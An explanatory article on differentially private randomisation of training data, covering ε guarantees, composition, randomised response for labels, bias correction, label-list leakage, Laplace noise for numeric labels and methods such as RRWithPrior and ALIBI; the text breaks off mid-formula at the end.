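# Differentially private randomisation of training data: guarantees, costs and limits

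## What does ε-differential privacy promise about a released training set?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing results from personal data without revealing much about any one person. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006, and Apple, Google and the US Census Bureau have used it since. Most uses protect a statistic or a trained model. A data holder can also randomise the training data itself, by flipping labels, adding noise to features or replacing real records with synthetic ones, and then release the result for others to train on.

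Suppose a hospital has records on 10,000 patients. Each record has features (age, sex, postcode, test results) and a label, such as whether the patient has diabetes. The hospital wants outside researchers to train a model that predicts the label, and the obvious precaution is to delete the patients' names.

In the mid-1990s, the Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for public employees released their medical records for research. It removed names, addresses and social security numbers but kept sex, zip code and date of birth. In *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) describe how Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, identified the records of the governor, William Weld. She bought the voter roll for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. Six people on it had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only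 one of those men lived in his zip code. Sweeney sent Weld's medical records to his office. She later estimated that zip code, sex and birth date probably single out 87% of Americans.

Blurring the identifying fields gives only limited protection. Under k-anonymity, every person's identifying fields must match those of at least k − 1 others. In an example from Fioretto and colleagues, two datasets each hide the same woman in a group of four, but only one row fits both groups, so anyone who holds both files can learn her credit score. An attacker can sometimes learn about a person without finding their row. Dwork and Roth (2013) point out in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that an urgent care centre sees only a handful of complaints on a given day, so a neighbour who knows the date of your visit can narrow your diagnosis to a short list.

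Exact averages can also reveal information about individuals. If a firm with 25 employees reports an average salary of $500,000, hires one person and then reports $505,000, the new employee earns $630,000. If the firm had added random noise to each average, nobody could have calculated that salary with confidence. Differential privacy builds on this idea by specifying how much randomness is enough.

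### The definition

Call two datasets neighbouring if they have the same size and differ in one record: one patient's row has become some other possible row. A randomiser M takes a dataset and outputs a random result, here a sanitised dataset. M satisfies ε-differential privacy (ε-DP) if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

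The probabilities come only from the randomiser's coin flips, so the guarantee does not depend on how patients or diseases are distributed. D and D′ can swap places, so the bound holds in both directions. S can be anything an outsider might look for in the release, such as "row 17 reads diabetic". At ε = 0 the output has the same distribution whatever the data were, which makes it perfectly private but useless. The bound weakens as ε grows.

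Differential privacy is a property of the randomiser, so nobody can verify it by inspecting the released file. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026) warns that generative models can memorise and reproduce real records, so even a file of invented patients needs the same proof of privacy as any other release. The paper also uses a slightly different definition of neighbour, in which D′ has one record more or fewer than D. Replacing a record amounts to one removal and one addition, so a guarantee of ε under this definition is only 2ε under replacement. Published values of ε are therefore hard to compare unless the reader knows which definition each one uses.

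Many practical randomisers, including those that add Gaussian noise, satisfy only a looser version, (ε,δ)-differential privacy:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

People often describe δ as the probability that the ε guarantee fails, which is close enough for most purposes. δ has to be very small, and lecture slides from OpenDP, a Harvard project for open-source privacy software, show why with a standard example. A "randomiser" that publishes the full record of one patient chosen at random satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, where n is the number of records, even though it always exposes someone.

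So δ should be well below 1/n. Ponomareva and colleagues mention 1/n^1.1 as a typical choice, which for 10,000 patients is about 0.00004, only 2.5 times smaller than 1/n. A randomiser that published each row in full with that probability would still satisfy the definition, and would expose at least one patient in roughly a third of releases. Sensible randomisers do not fail like this, but the definition permits it, which is presumably why OpenDP prefers a value like 2^−50. Label flipping and Laplace noise avoid the problem because both work with δ = 0.

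### Turning ε into numbers

Suppose an attacker knows every record in the hospital's data except one, and believes there is a 1% chance that this last patient has diabetes, or odds of 1 to 99. After seeing the released file, the attacker can use Bayes' rule to update those odds, multiplying them by the probability of that file if the patient is diabetic divided by its probability if not. The two cases are neighbouring datasets, so ε-DP caps this ratio at e^ε. At ε = 1 the odds can reach 2.72 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. At ε = 8 they can reach 2,981 to 99, or about 97%.

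ε-differential privacy also limits how well an attacker who knows that the true dataset is either D or D′ can guess which it is. If the attacker considers both equally likely before seeing the release, the odds in favour of the likelier dataset afterwards are at most e^ε to 1, whatever the release contains. The guess is therefore right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

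| ε | e^ε | A 1% belief can rise to at most | A guess between two equally likely neighbours is right at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

Statisticians may prefer to state the guarantee in terms of error rates. In the form OpenDP uses, an attacker's true positive rate is at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker with a false positive rate of 1% has a true positive rate of at most 2.7%. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) traces this interpretation to Wasserman and Zhou, and describes it as meaning that a test rejects a hypothesis about equally often whether or not the hypothesis is true.

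All these figures are upper bounds on what the strongest attacker could achieve against the worst-case pair of datasets, and a real attacker may achieve far less. By ε = 8, though, the bound is so high that any remaining protection must come from something other than the theorem.

### What the release may still teach

The arithmetic above assumed an attacker who already knew every other patient's record. This case is the simplest to analyse because such an attacker can learn nothing new about the other patients from the release. An attacker who knows less will learn about the other patients, and through them about the patient in question.

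The usual fix is to compare what the attacker would believe after the real release with what they would believe after a release that left out this patient's data. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies such readings to the 2020 US census, allows the attacker any prior, including one in which records depend on each other. Removing a patient's data changes each likelihood in Bayes' rule by a factor of at most e^ε. Likelihoods appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so the two beliefs can differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε). This limits how much the patient's own record adds to what the attacker can infer, but not how much the attacker learns from everyone else's records.

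In Dwork and Roth's example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who knows that a man smokes raises his premiums. The study has harmed him, but it would have reached the same finding without him, so in their view it has not leaked his information. The same applies to the hospital's sanitised data. If they show that people over 60 with a certain test result almost always have diabetes, anyone who knows a man's age and test result can infer that he probably has it, whether or not he was ever a patient there. A training set that prevented such inferences would be useless for training. ε-DP was never meant to prevent them, though one may still feel that the man has lost some privacy, and how far such inferences can go is a serious empirical question.

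### Why protect the data and not the model?

The main reason is a property called post-processing. Let g be any computation on the sanitised data that does not look at the originals again, and write g⁻¹(S) for the set of sanitised datasets that g turns into something in S. Then

Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ g⁻¹(S)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ g⁻¹(S)] = e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S].

If g flips coins of its own, the same line holds for each way they might land, and so on average.

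Training a neural network on the sanitised file is one such g, and so is training five hundred networks and publishing the weights of the best one. Neither causes any further loss of privacy. Methods that protect the training process, such as DP-SGD, read the true records on every run, so each extra run uses up more of the allowance. Ponomareva and colleagues add that only certain software and models support these methods, and that staff cannot debug with the sensitive examples, filter them or label them by hand, because they may not look at them. Staff can do all of this with a sanitised dataset.

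Linking the file to a voter roll, as Sweeney did, is also post-processing. Her attack is another choice of g, so the bound covers it. The same is true of any future attack, even one that uses data that do not exist yet.

The condition about the originals is easy to break by accident. If the hospital scores the outside models on its true records and publishes the ranking, the ranking is a new release with its own privacy loss. The same applies if it draws ten sanitised versions and picks the one closest to the real data.

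### What adds up and what does not

Suppose the hospital sanitises the same records twice, with fresh randomness, using ε₁ the first time and ε₂ the second, and releases both versions. The probabilities of the two outputs multiply, so their ratios do too, and e^(ε₁) times e^(ε₂) is e^(ε₁+ε₂). The two releases together therefore satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂)-DP. This property is called sequential composition, and it is why people call ε a privacy budget. Intuitively, someone who holds several noisy copies of one record can average the noise away. Guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, ICO's *Differential privacy*, gives the example of a yearly dataset that takes ten queries at ε = 0.1 each. The total ε is 1 after the first year and 5 after five years.

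Many small releases cost less than their sum if one accepts a little δ. For k releases at ε each, a result called advanced composition gives a total of

√(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1),

where δ′ is the extra slack. With δ′ = 0.00001, a hundred releases at ε = 0.1 come to about 5.9 instead of 10. For five releases at ε = 1 the formula gives about 19, which is worse than plain addition, so it is no help to a hospital that publishes once a year.

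If the hospital randomises each of 10,000 records independently, the privacy parameter for the whole release is still ε, not 10,000ε. Two neighbouring datasets differ in only one row, so when we compare their probabilities of producing the same output, the factors for all the other rows cancel and the remaining ratio is at most e^ε. Without this property, called parallel composition, the bound would grow with the number of records and become too weak to be useful for a training set.

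The stated ε assumes that each person has one row. Two datasets that differ in k records are separated by k single-record changes, each of which can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^ε. An ε guarantee for one record therefore becomes a kε guarantee for k records, a property called group privacy. Ponomareva and colleagues find it reassuring that a user with two accounts has an effective ε of 2 instead of 1, and does not lose all protection. But a patient with ten visits, each a separate row at ε = 1, has an effective ε of 10, and a 1% suspicion about something that shows in every visit could rise to 99.6%.

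Group privacy also limits what anyone can learn from the release. Any two datasets of n records differ in at most n of them, so their probabilities of producing any given output are within a factor of e^(nε) of each other. With the hospital's 10,000 records and ε = 1/10,000, any given release is at most about 2.7 times as likely as it would be if all the patients were different. The release is useful for learning only if n is well above 1/ε.

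The hospital therefore has to decide what counts as one record, called the privacy unit. It might be a visit, or everything the hospital holds on a patient. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting at least everything one user contributed, wherever possible. The hospital could merge each patient's visits into one row, or keep only a few visits per patient and set the privacy budget to cover them. If many hospitals pool their data, each may want all its patients to count as one unit, but that leaves very few units, and fine-tuning a language model privately typically takes tens of thousands. Whichever unit is chosen, the same fact can appear in more than one. A diagnosis that runs in a family may appear in five people's records, which makes the protection for that fact five times weaker.

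### Who adds the noise, and to which columns

The hospital example so far uses the central model, in which the hospital holds the true data and patients have to trust it. In the local model, each person adds noise to their own record before anyone collects it, for example on their phone, so a dishonest or hacked collector can leak only noisy data.

Local noise, which each person adds to their own data, makes results much less accurate than noise added centrally. Fioretto and colleagues compute the average age of 10,000 people, with ages from 0 to 100, in the central model at ε = 0.5. One person can move the average by at most 0.01 years, so a little noise is enough, and the answer is within about 0.06 years of the truth 95% of the time. If each person added noise to their own age at the same ε, the error on the average would be around five and a half years, larger by a factor of roughly √n,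 where n is the number of people. According to the ICO, deployments of the local model often use a higher ε for this reason. The collector can also still see that a person took part, because local noise makes only the content of the record deniable.

A hospital that collects true records and then flips each label independently needs its patients' trust, as in the central model, but loses as much accuracy as it would in the local model. The method is simple, though, and it produces a file with one row per patient that ordinary training software can read.

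Flipping only the labels leaves the features unprotected. Under label differential privacy, neighbouring datasets differ in one label, and the features are released unchanged. This may be reasonable for an advertiser who already knows everything about its users except what they clicked, but it would protect the hospital's patients poorly. With birth date, sex and postcode visible, Sweeney's method would still find the governor's row and every test result in it. Only the diabetes label would be in doubt, and even that may be easy to guess from the features. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, notes that if the data yield an accurate model, the features must have been good proxies for the label.

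### How large may ε be?

There is no agreed value for ε. Ponomareva and colleagues treat anything below 10 as reasonable and anything below 1 as strong. *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study based on interviews with experts, found values from 0.001 to 20 in use. Five of the experts considered values of 4 or less common or ideal, but industry often uses higher ones. In the table above, a 1% suspicion could end anywhere between 1% and near certainty for values of ε from 0.001 to 20.

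Many researchers regard the choice of parameters as a serious obstacle. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) calls it "arguably the most important challenge" for practitioners. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) criticises existing guidance for mostly listing the values other people chose. NIST, the US standards agency, worries that without standards a vendor can tell customers that re-identification is impossible. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, March 2025) are meant to help buyers judge such claims.

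Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, propose deriving ε from the harm a data holder will accept. The data holder considers the ratio between the odds an attacker would give to a sensitive fact if the person is in the data and the odds if the person is not, and decides how much the release may raise it. The limit can depend on the ratio before the release. In their example, a ratio of 0.1 may rise tenfold, since it still ends no higher than 1, but a ratio of 1 may only double. The strictest limit determines ε. They use the add-or-remove convention, under which two possible values of one record are two steps apart, so doubling means e^(2ε) ≤ 2. This caps ε at about 0.35, a limit few deployed systems would meet.

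Cyffers thinks this complaint is misplaced, because privacy risk is hard to estimate in context by any measure and ε only makes the difficulty visible. Few people could say how accurate a classifier must be for a given job, yet nobody proposes to abandon accuracy as a measure. Saying that no one knows how to set ε also pushes data holders towards methods with no guarantee. This seems right as far as it goes. The hospital's realistic alternative is to delete the names, which avoids arguments about ε because it offers no bound.

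Cyffers's defence of large values of ε is less convincing. She considers randomised response, where a person reports the truth with a fixed probability and otherwise gives a random other answer. Telling the truth 75% of the time corresponds to ε = 1.1 for a yes/no question and ε = 9.33 for a choice among 3,790 emoji, so she argues that a large ε can be as protective as a small one. But for an attacker who had no idea of the answer, the chance of guessing it rises from one in two to three in four in the yes/no case, and from one in 3,790 to three in four in the emoji case. These outcomes are equally bad if what matters is how confident the attacker ends up, but the emoji case is worse if what matters is how much the release raised that confidence, which is what differential privacy measures. Pathiraja and Reiter's method at least makes the data holder state which of the two it cares about.

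Cyffers is most persuasive on the ways to make ε look small. Apple advertised an ε of 1 for its first deployment but allowed 16 a day. When n participants each add Gaussian noise, moving the accounting from the local to the central model divides the reported ε by about √n without any extra noise. Under label privacy, ε doesn't cover the features. A hospital that reports ε = 1 for one label in one visit may well protect its patients less than one that reports ε = 4 for everything it holds on them.

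## How often must labels be flipped to reach a given ε?

The usual way to randomise a label is randomised response, a survey technique that the statistician S. L. Warner proposed in 1965, four decades before differential privacy. His aim was to ask people embarrassing questions without tempting them to lie.

Suppose an interviewer wants to know how many people have evaded tax. Each respondent secretly rolls a die. If it shows one to five, they answer the question "Have you evaded tax?", and if it shows six, they answer "Have you never evaded tax?" The interviewer hears only a yes or a no and doesn't know which question was answered, so a yes doesn't prove that the respondent evaded tax.

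Let p be the probability of getting the first question, here 5/6. An evader says yes with probability p and an honest taxpayer with probability 1 − p, so a yes multiplies the odds of evasion by p/(1 − p), here 5. ε-DP allows a factor of at most e^ε, which means the die provides ε = ln 5, or about 1.6. To reach any other ε, set p/(1 − p) = e^ε and solve:

p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

The hospital can apply this rule to its diabetes labels by keeping each one with probability p and flipping it otherwise. At ε = 1, it keeps 73% of the labels and flips 27%. An attacker who has no prior opinion and believes the released label is therefore right 73% of the time, which is the highest accuracy that ε = 1 allows.

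The rule uses the whole privacy budget. Kairouz, Bonawitz and Ramage (2016), in *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy*, prove that for yes/no labels, no other ε-DP method of randomising each label separately gives a better worst-case estimate of the true shares, at any ε and under any measure of error. This is because adding more noise to Warner's output can reproduce any other such method.

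### More than two classes

With K possible labels, the hospital keeps the true one with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and releases each of the others with probability 1/(e^ε + K − 1). *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) proves privacy case by case, by comparing how likely two possible true labels, a and b, are to produce a released label c. The ratio of a's probability to b's is 1 if c is neither label, e^ε if c is a, and e^(−ε) if c is b, so it never exceeds e^ε.

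The share of labels that survive falls quickly as K grows:

| ε | 2 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 11% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 15% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 69% | 17% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 98% | 86% | 36% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% | 75% |

With K classes, half the labels stay unchanged when e^ε = K − 1, which means ε = 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. With a thousand classes, nearly every label is flipped at ε = 1, but only about 4% are at ε = 10.

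A file in which 98% of the labels are wrong can still be informative. With 1,000 classes and ε = 3, the true label is 20 times as likely to appear as any particular wrong one. In a large enough group of patients who share a diagnosis, that diagnosis will still be the most common label.

### Correcting the counts

Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients have diabetes, and the hospital flips the labels at ε = 1. About 731 of the diabetic patients keep their label, and about 2,420 of the other 9,000 patients are wrongly labelled diabetic. The released file therefore lists about 3,150 patients as diabetic, about three times the true number, and fewer than a quarter of them have the disease.

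Because the hospital can publish p without weakening the guarantee, anyone can correct this. If π is the true share of diabetic patients and m the share in the released file, then on average

m = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)π, so the estimate of π is (m − (1 − p))/(2p − 1).

If the coin flips give 3,120 diabetic labels, the estimate is (0.3120 − 0.2689)/0.4621 = 0.093, or about 930 patients. *Private Machine Learning via Randomised Response* (Barber, 2020) gives the same correction for votes in an election, though its printed formula has a plus sign in place of the first minus sign here.

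For K classes, write the flipping probabilities as a K × K matrix Q, with a row for each true label and a column for each released one. The released shares are on average the true shares multiplied by Q, so multiplying them by the inverse of Q recovers the true shares. The inverse has (e^ε + K − 2)/(e^ε − 1) on the diagonal and −1/(e^ε − 1) everywhere else. For each class this comes to

estimated share = ((e^ε + K − 1) × released share − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

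In small groups, the estimated count can be negative. In a ward of 100 patients, five of them diabetic, the file should show about 29 diabetic labels, again at ε = 1. If it shows 24, the corrected number of diabetic patients is −6. About a quarter of releases for a ward like this give an estimate below zero. Kairouz and colleagues suggest setting negative shares to zero and rescaling the rest, or moving to the nearest set of shares that is possible. Either repair gives plausible numbers but introduces a little bias, which matters if someone later adds up the figures from many wards.

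### What the correction costs

Dividing by 2p − 1 removes the bias but magnifies the random error. For the hospital as a whole, the coin flips alone give the estimate a standard error of about 96 patients, so 95% of releases would give an estimate between roughly 810 and 1,190 diabetic patients.

When half the patients are positive, the released labels are also balanced, so the share of positives among them has the same variance as the share among the true labels. Correcting for the flips divides that variance by (2p − 1)², so n flipped labels give the same precision as (2p − 1)²n true ones. For the same precision, the hospital needs 4.7 times as many labels at ε = 1 and about 400 times as many at ε = 0.1. When ε is small, (2p − 1)² is close to ε²/4, so halving ε quadruples the number of labels needed.

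Rare labels cost more. *Improving Frequency Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2019) gives an exact error for two classes, under which the variance of one estimated share is

(π(1 − π) + e^ε/(e^ε − 1)²)/n.

The first term is ordinary sampling error and the second comes from flipping. Since the second does not depend on π, it dominates when π(1 − π) is small. The next table shows how many flipped labels are needed to match one true label when estimating the share of a class.

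| ε | 2 classes, 50% each | 2 classes, share of 10% | 10 classes, 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 1,100 | 9,200 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 45 | 270 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 11 | 47 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The last column uses a factor from Kairouz and colleagues, ((e^ε + K − 1)/(e^ε − 1))², which holds when all K classes are equally common. With 100 classes and ε = 1, it reaches 3,500. A variance formula in *Frequency Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2021) implies that if the hospital flips labels among 100 diagnoses at ε = 1, its estimated count for a diagnosis that none of its 10,000 patients has will typically be off by nearly 600.

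Other randomisers do better than randomised response when there are many classes and ε is small. Google's RAPPOR, which the company has used to collect statistics from Chrome, replaces the label with a row of K yes/no answers, one per class, and flips each separately. By the formulas in Kairouz and colleagues, RAPPOR needs about 400 times as many labels with 100 classes and ε = 1, while randomised response needs 3,500 times as many. But at ε = 4.6, the factor is about 13 for RAPPOR and 4 for randomised response. RAPPOR also leaves each patient with dozens of contradictory diagnoses, which ordinary classification software does not accept as a label.

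Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2014) find in *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* that, for small ε, even the best local randomiser reduces the effective sample size from n to about ε²n when an analyst has to tell which of two distributions the data came from.

### Training on flipped labels

Researchers who download the file probably want to predict each patient's risk, and the same bias affects those predictions. A model fitted to the uncorrected released labels predicts how likely a patient is to be labelled diabetic in the file. At ε = 1, a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a prediction of about 32%, and one with a true risk of 90% gets about 68%. Accurate predictions of the released label always lie between 27% and 73%, so a clinic that refers everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would refer every patient.

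Barber shows that a standard model fitted directly to randomised data does not, in general, converge on the true model as the amount of data grows. It does converge if the fitting accounts for the known flipping process, provided that the model can represent the truth and the flipping matrix has an inverse.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to do this with a neural network. Backward correction changes the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. For a patient whose released label is diabetic at ε = 1, the corrected loss is 1.58 times the loss for "diabetic" minus 0.58 times the loss for "not diabetic". These weights come from the inverse matrix, and the corrected loss, averaged over the coin flips, equals the loss on the true label. At ε = 0.1 the weights become 10.5 and −9.5, so single records push the model strongly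 in opposite directions.

Forward correction keeps the loss function unchanged and applies the flipping probabilities to the model's prediction. If the model gives a patient a 90% risk, training compares the released label with the probability after flipping, 68%. This method avoids inverting the matrix, and it worked better than backward correction in the experiments by Patrini and colleagues.

Flipping labels moves the label probabilities closer together but keeps their order, so the best possible classifier for naming the likeliest label stays the same. Patrini and colleagues caution that this helps only models flexible enough to approach that classifier, and only with enough data. Simple linear models can end up close to random guessing even when the noise is mild.

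Their paper is about labelling mistakes rather than privacy, but randomised response produces what that literature calls symmetric label noise, in which every wrong label is equally likely. The hospital's case is unusually convenient because it knows its flipping matrix exactly and the flips don't depend on the features. When crowd workers mislabel images, nobody knows the error rates, and Patrini and colleagues found that estimating them was the bottleneck. Human mistakes also cluster on hard examples and similar classes.

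Anyone who uses results from that literature has to check how each paper defines its noise level. *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) converts ε into a noise level of K/(e^ε + K − 1), which is the share of labels that the randomiser redraws from all K classes. For ten classes at ε = 0.5, the noise level is 94%, but 15% of the labels are still correct because some redraws pick the true class. Under this convention, 90% noise on ten classes corresponds to ε = 0.75. If instead 90% of the labels were wrong, spread evenly over the other nine classes, every label would be equally likely whatever the true class, so ε would be 0 and a model could learn nothing from the labels.

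The hospital must also randomise each label only once. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021) draws one randomised label per example and reuses it in every pass over the data. If the hospital instead randomised the labels again at ε = 1 for each of 100 passes, a majority vote over a patient's 100 labels would get the true label wrong less than once in a million.

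### The list of labels can leak

The K-class rule assumes that the K labels are already public. Suppose the hospital instead compiles the list from its own records, and only one patient there has a particular rare hereditary disease. The disease goes on the list, and the randomiser then assigns it to other patients by chance. With 100 diagnoses and ε = 1, it would appear in about 98 of the 10,000 rows. Without that patient it could not appear at all, so anyone who sees the file can tell that someone at the hospital has the disease.

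No value of ε solves this problem. Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy in Continual Learning*, prove that releasing a classifier whose possible outputs are the labels found in its training data violates (ε,δ)-DP for every δ below 1, even if the training was private. The proof generalises the hospital's problem, since adding one record can give a nonzero probability to an output that previously had none.

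The safe course is to take the list from somewhere else, such as a published catalogue of diagnoses. Tobaben and colleagues show that a fixed list preserves the guarantee, and that labels missing from it can be mapped to others or dropped before private training. But in a file with one row per patient, a missing row would reveal that the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, so the hospital should put unlisted diagnoses in a category such as "other".

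In their experiments, which fine-tuned pre-trained models privately, an overly long list did little harm. It does more harm in randomised response, because the probability of keeping a label falls as K grows. At ε = 1, going from 10 labels to 20 cuts the share kept from 23% to 13%, even if no patient has any of the added labels. A data holder with outside knowledge of which labels are likely can flip among only those, a variant covered in the next section.

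The hospital could also choose the list from its data with a separate private procedure, but that uses some of the privacy budget and loses small classes. Tobaben and colleagues calculate that at ε = 1 and δ = 10^−7, such a procedure has at least a 99% chance of leaving out a label with fewer than 13 examples. With δ = 0, it could never include a label known only from the data.

### Numerical labels

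If the label is a number, such as the length of a hospital stay, the hospital can add noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density at z is proportional to exp(−|z|/b). The scale b is also the average size of the noise. For two possible true values y and y′, the densities of any released value differ by a factor of at most exp(|y − y′|/b). If all labels lie in a range of width R, the worst case is exp(R/b), so setting

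b = R/ε

gives ε-DP. As with the list of classes, the hospital has to choose the range without looking at the data, and move any value outside it to the nearest end.

With a range of 0 to 30 days and ε = 1, the noise has an average magnitude of 30 days and a standard deviation of 42 days. A patient who stayed two days may well be recorded as staying −25 days. If true stays have a standard deviation of 5 days, estimating the average stay to the same precision takes 73 times as many noisy labels as true ones. Narrowing the range to 0 to 10 days would cut the noise variance to a ninth, but every longer stay would be recorded as 10 days before noise is added.

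Raising negative stays to 0 and lowering those above 30 days to 30 is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but it biases the averages. A two-day stay, for example, would appear as ten days on average. Without this clipping, the noise averages to zero. *Optimal Unbiased Randomizers for Regression with Label Differential Privacy* (2023) proves that for squared error, among other losses, the best predictor stays the same after randomisation if and only if each released label equals the true one on average. Unclipped Laplace noise meets this condition, so training on the noisy labels needs no correction like the one for flipped classes.

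In *Regression with Label Differential Privacy* (2022), Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues avoid extreme values by sorting the labels into bins, giving each bin one representative number and applying the K-class rule to the bins. They prove that, with bins chosen to suit the distribution of labels, no ε-DP randomiser keeps the released labels closer to the true ones on average. In tests at ε = 0.5, the best alternative had about 1.5 times the squared error of their method on both advertising and census data. *RPWithPrior* (2026) avoids rounding error by randomising over a continuous interval instead of bins.

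Closeness to the true labels is an imperfect goal. Flipping between bins pulls high values down and low values up on average. Unless the learner corrects for this bias, it remains no matter how many records there are. Laplace noise is larger but averages out, so it may be the better choice when the dataset is very large.

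## How much accuracy can a model recover from flipped labels?

When there are few classes and ε is 3 or more, plain randomised response leaves little room for improvement. In 2021 Ghazi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. At ε = 3, when 69% of labels survive, a network trained on the flipped labels classified 89.9% of new images correctly, compared with 95.0% when trained on the true labels. Accuracy fell to 82.4% at ε = 2 and 60.0% at ε = 1, although at ε = 1 77% of the training labels were wrong.

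More classes make the problem much harder. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10, so each class has a tenth as many examples and each label is less likely to stay unchanged at a given ε. A network trained on the true labels reached 76.4% accuracy. With flipped labels, accuracy fell to 46.3% at ε = 4 and 21.0% at ε = 3.

To do better, a method needs information from a source other than the private label. Most methods use the features, which label differential privacy treats as public.

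### Choosing among fewer labels

Suppose the hospital wants to randomise one patient's diagnosis, which has four possible values, at ε = 1. Plain randomised response would release the true diagnosis with probability 48%. But the hospital has a prior, which assigns the four values probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% without using this patient's diagnosis.

RRWithPrior, which Ghazi and colleagues proposed, releases only labels from among the k likeliest. If the true label is one of them, the method applies randomised response to those k. Otherwise it picks one of the k at random. The chance of releasing the true label is therefore

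w_k = e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) × (total prior probability of the k likeliest labels),

and the method uses whichever k makes this largest.

| k | Chance of keeping a label on the list | Chance that the true label is on the list | Chance of releasing the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 73% | 85% | 62% |
| 3 | 58% | 95% | 55% |
| 4 | 48% | 100% | 48% |

Here the best choice is k = 2. The method then releases the most likely diagnosis with probability 73% if it is the true one, 27% if the second most likely is true, and 50% if neither is. The largest ratio between these probabilities is e^1, or about 2.7, which is the most that ε-DP allows when ε = 1. The choice of k doesn't weaken the guarantee because it depends only on the prior.

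Ghazi and colleagues prove that no other ε-DP method releases the true label more often under the same prior. Write q(b|a) for the probability of releasing b when the truth is a. ε-DP requires q(b|a) to be at least e^(−ε) times q(b|b), and the probabilities for each a must sum to 1, so

q(a|a) + e^(−ε) × (sum of q(b|b) over all other labels b) ≤ 1.

Maximising the chance of a correct release under these constraints is a linear program, so some optimal solution lies at a corner of the allowed region. At each corner other than the origin, q(a|a) = e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) for some set of k labels and q(a|a) = 0 for the rest. The best set of size k contains the k most likely labels, which is the set RRWithPrior uses.

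But labels can be mostly correct and still be useless for training. When the most likely label is more than e^ε times as likely as the next, the method uses k = 1 and releases that label regardless of the true one. Suppose the hospital uses its 10% diabetes rate as the prior for every patient. "Not diabetic" is then nine times as likely as "diabetic", so at any ε below 2.2 the method would label all 10,000 patients as not diabetic. Those labels would be 90% correct, compared with 73% for plain flipping at ε = 1, but a model couldn't learn to predict diabetes from them. To avoid this, the prior has to vary from patient to patient.

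### Getting the prior from the data

Ghazi and colleagues get a separate prior for each record by training in stages. The hospital would split its records into two parts without looking at the labels. It would apply plain randomised response to the labels in the first part and train a model on the result. That model would predict label probabilities for each patient in the second part, and RRWithPrior would use those as priors. The hospital would then train a final model on the randomised labels from both parts.

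Each true label passes through a randomiser only once, so the whole procedure satisfies ε-label DP, even if the hospital also publishes the intermediate model. The procedure can have more than two stages, with each new part using priors from the latest model.

On CIFAR-10, the second stage raised accuracy from 60.0% to 63.7% at ε = 1 and from 89.9% to 92.2% at ε = 3. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 21.0% to 28.7% at ε = 3. At ε = 8, it made almost no difference on either dataset. A third stage typically added another one or two percentage points. The gains are probably modest because the first model, which supplies the priors, is trained on only part of the data, with heavily flipped labels.

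The method also helped predict film ratings. On MovieLens-1M, which has a million ratings from 6,040 people, the typical error at ε = 1 fell from 1.12 stars with plain flipping to 1.03 with two stages. Without privacy, it was 0.87.

### Releasing a noisy vector

RRWithPrior has to fix the prior before it randomises the label, so it cannot use a better prior that becomes available later. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (Malek, Mironov and colleagues, 2021) presents ALIBI, a method that randomises the label first and applies the prior afterwards. ALIBI writes each label as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other, and adds Laplace noise to each entry. Changing a label changes two entries by 1 each, so noise of scale 2/ε gives ε-DP.

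During training, Bayes' rule combines the noisy vector with the model's current prediction. If the vector has entries o₁, …, o_K and the noise has scale λ, the weight of class c is

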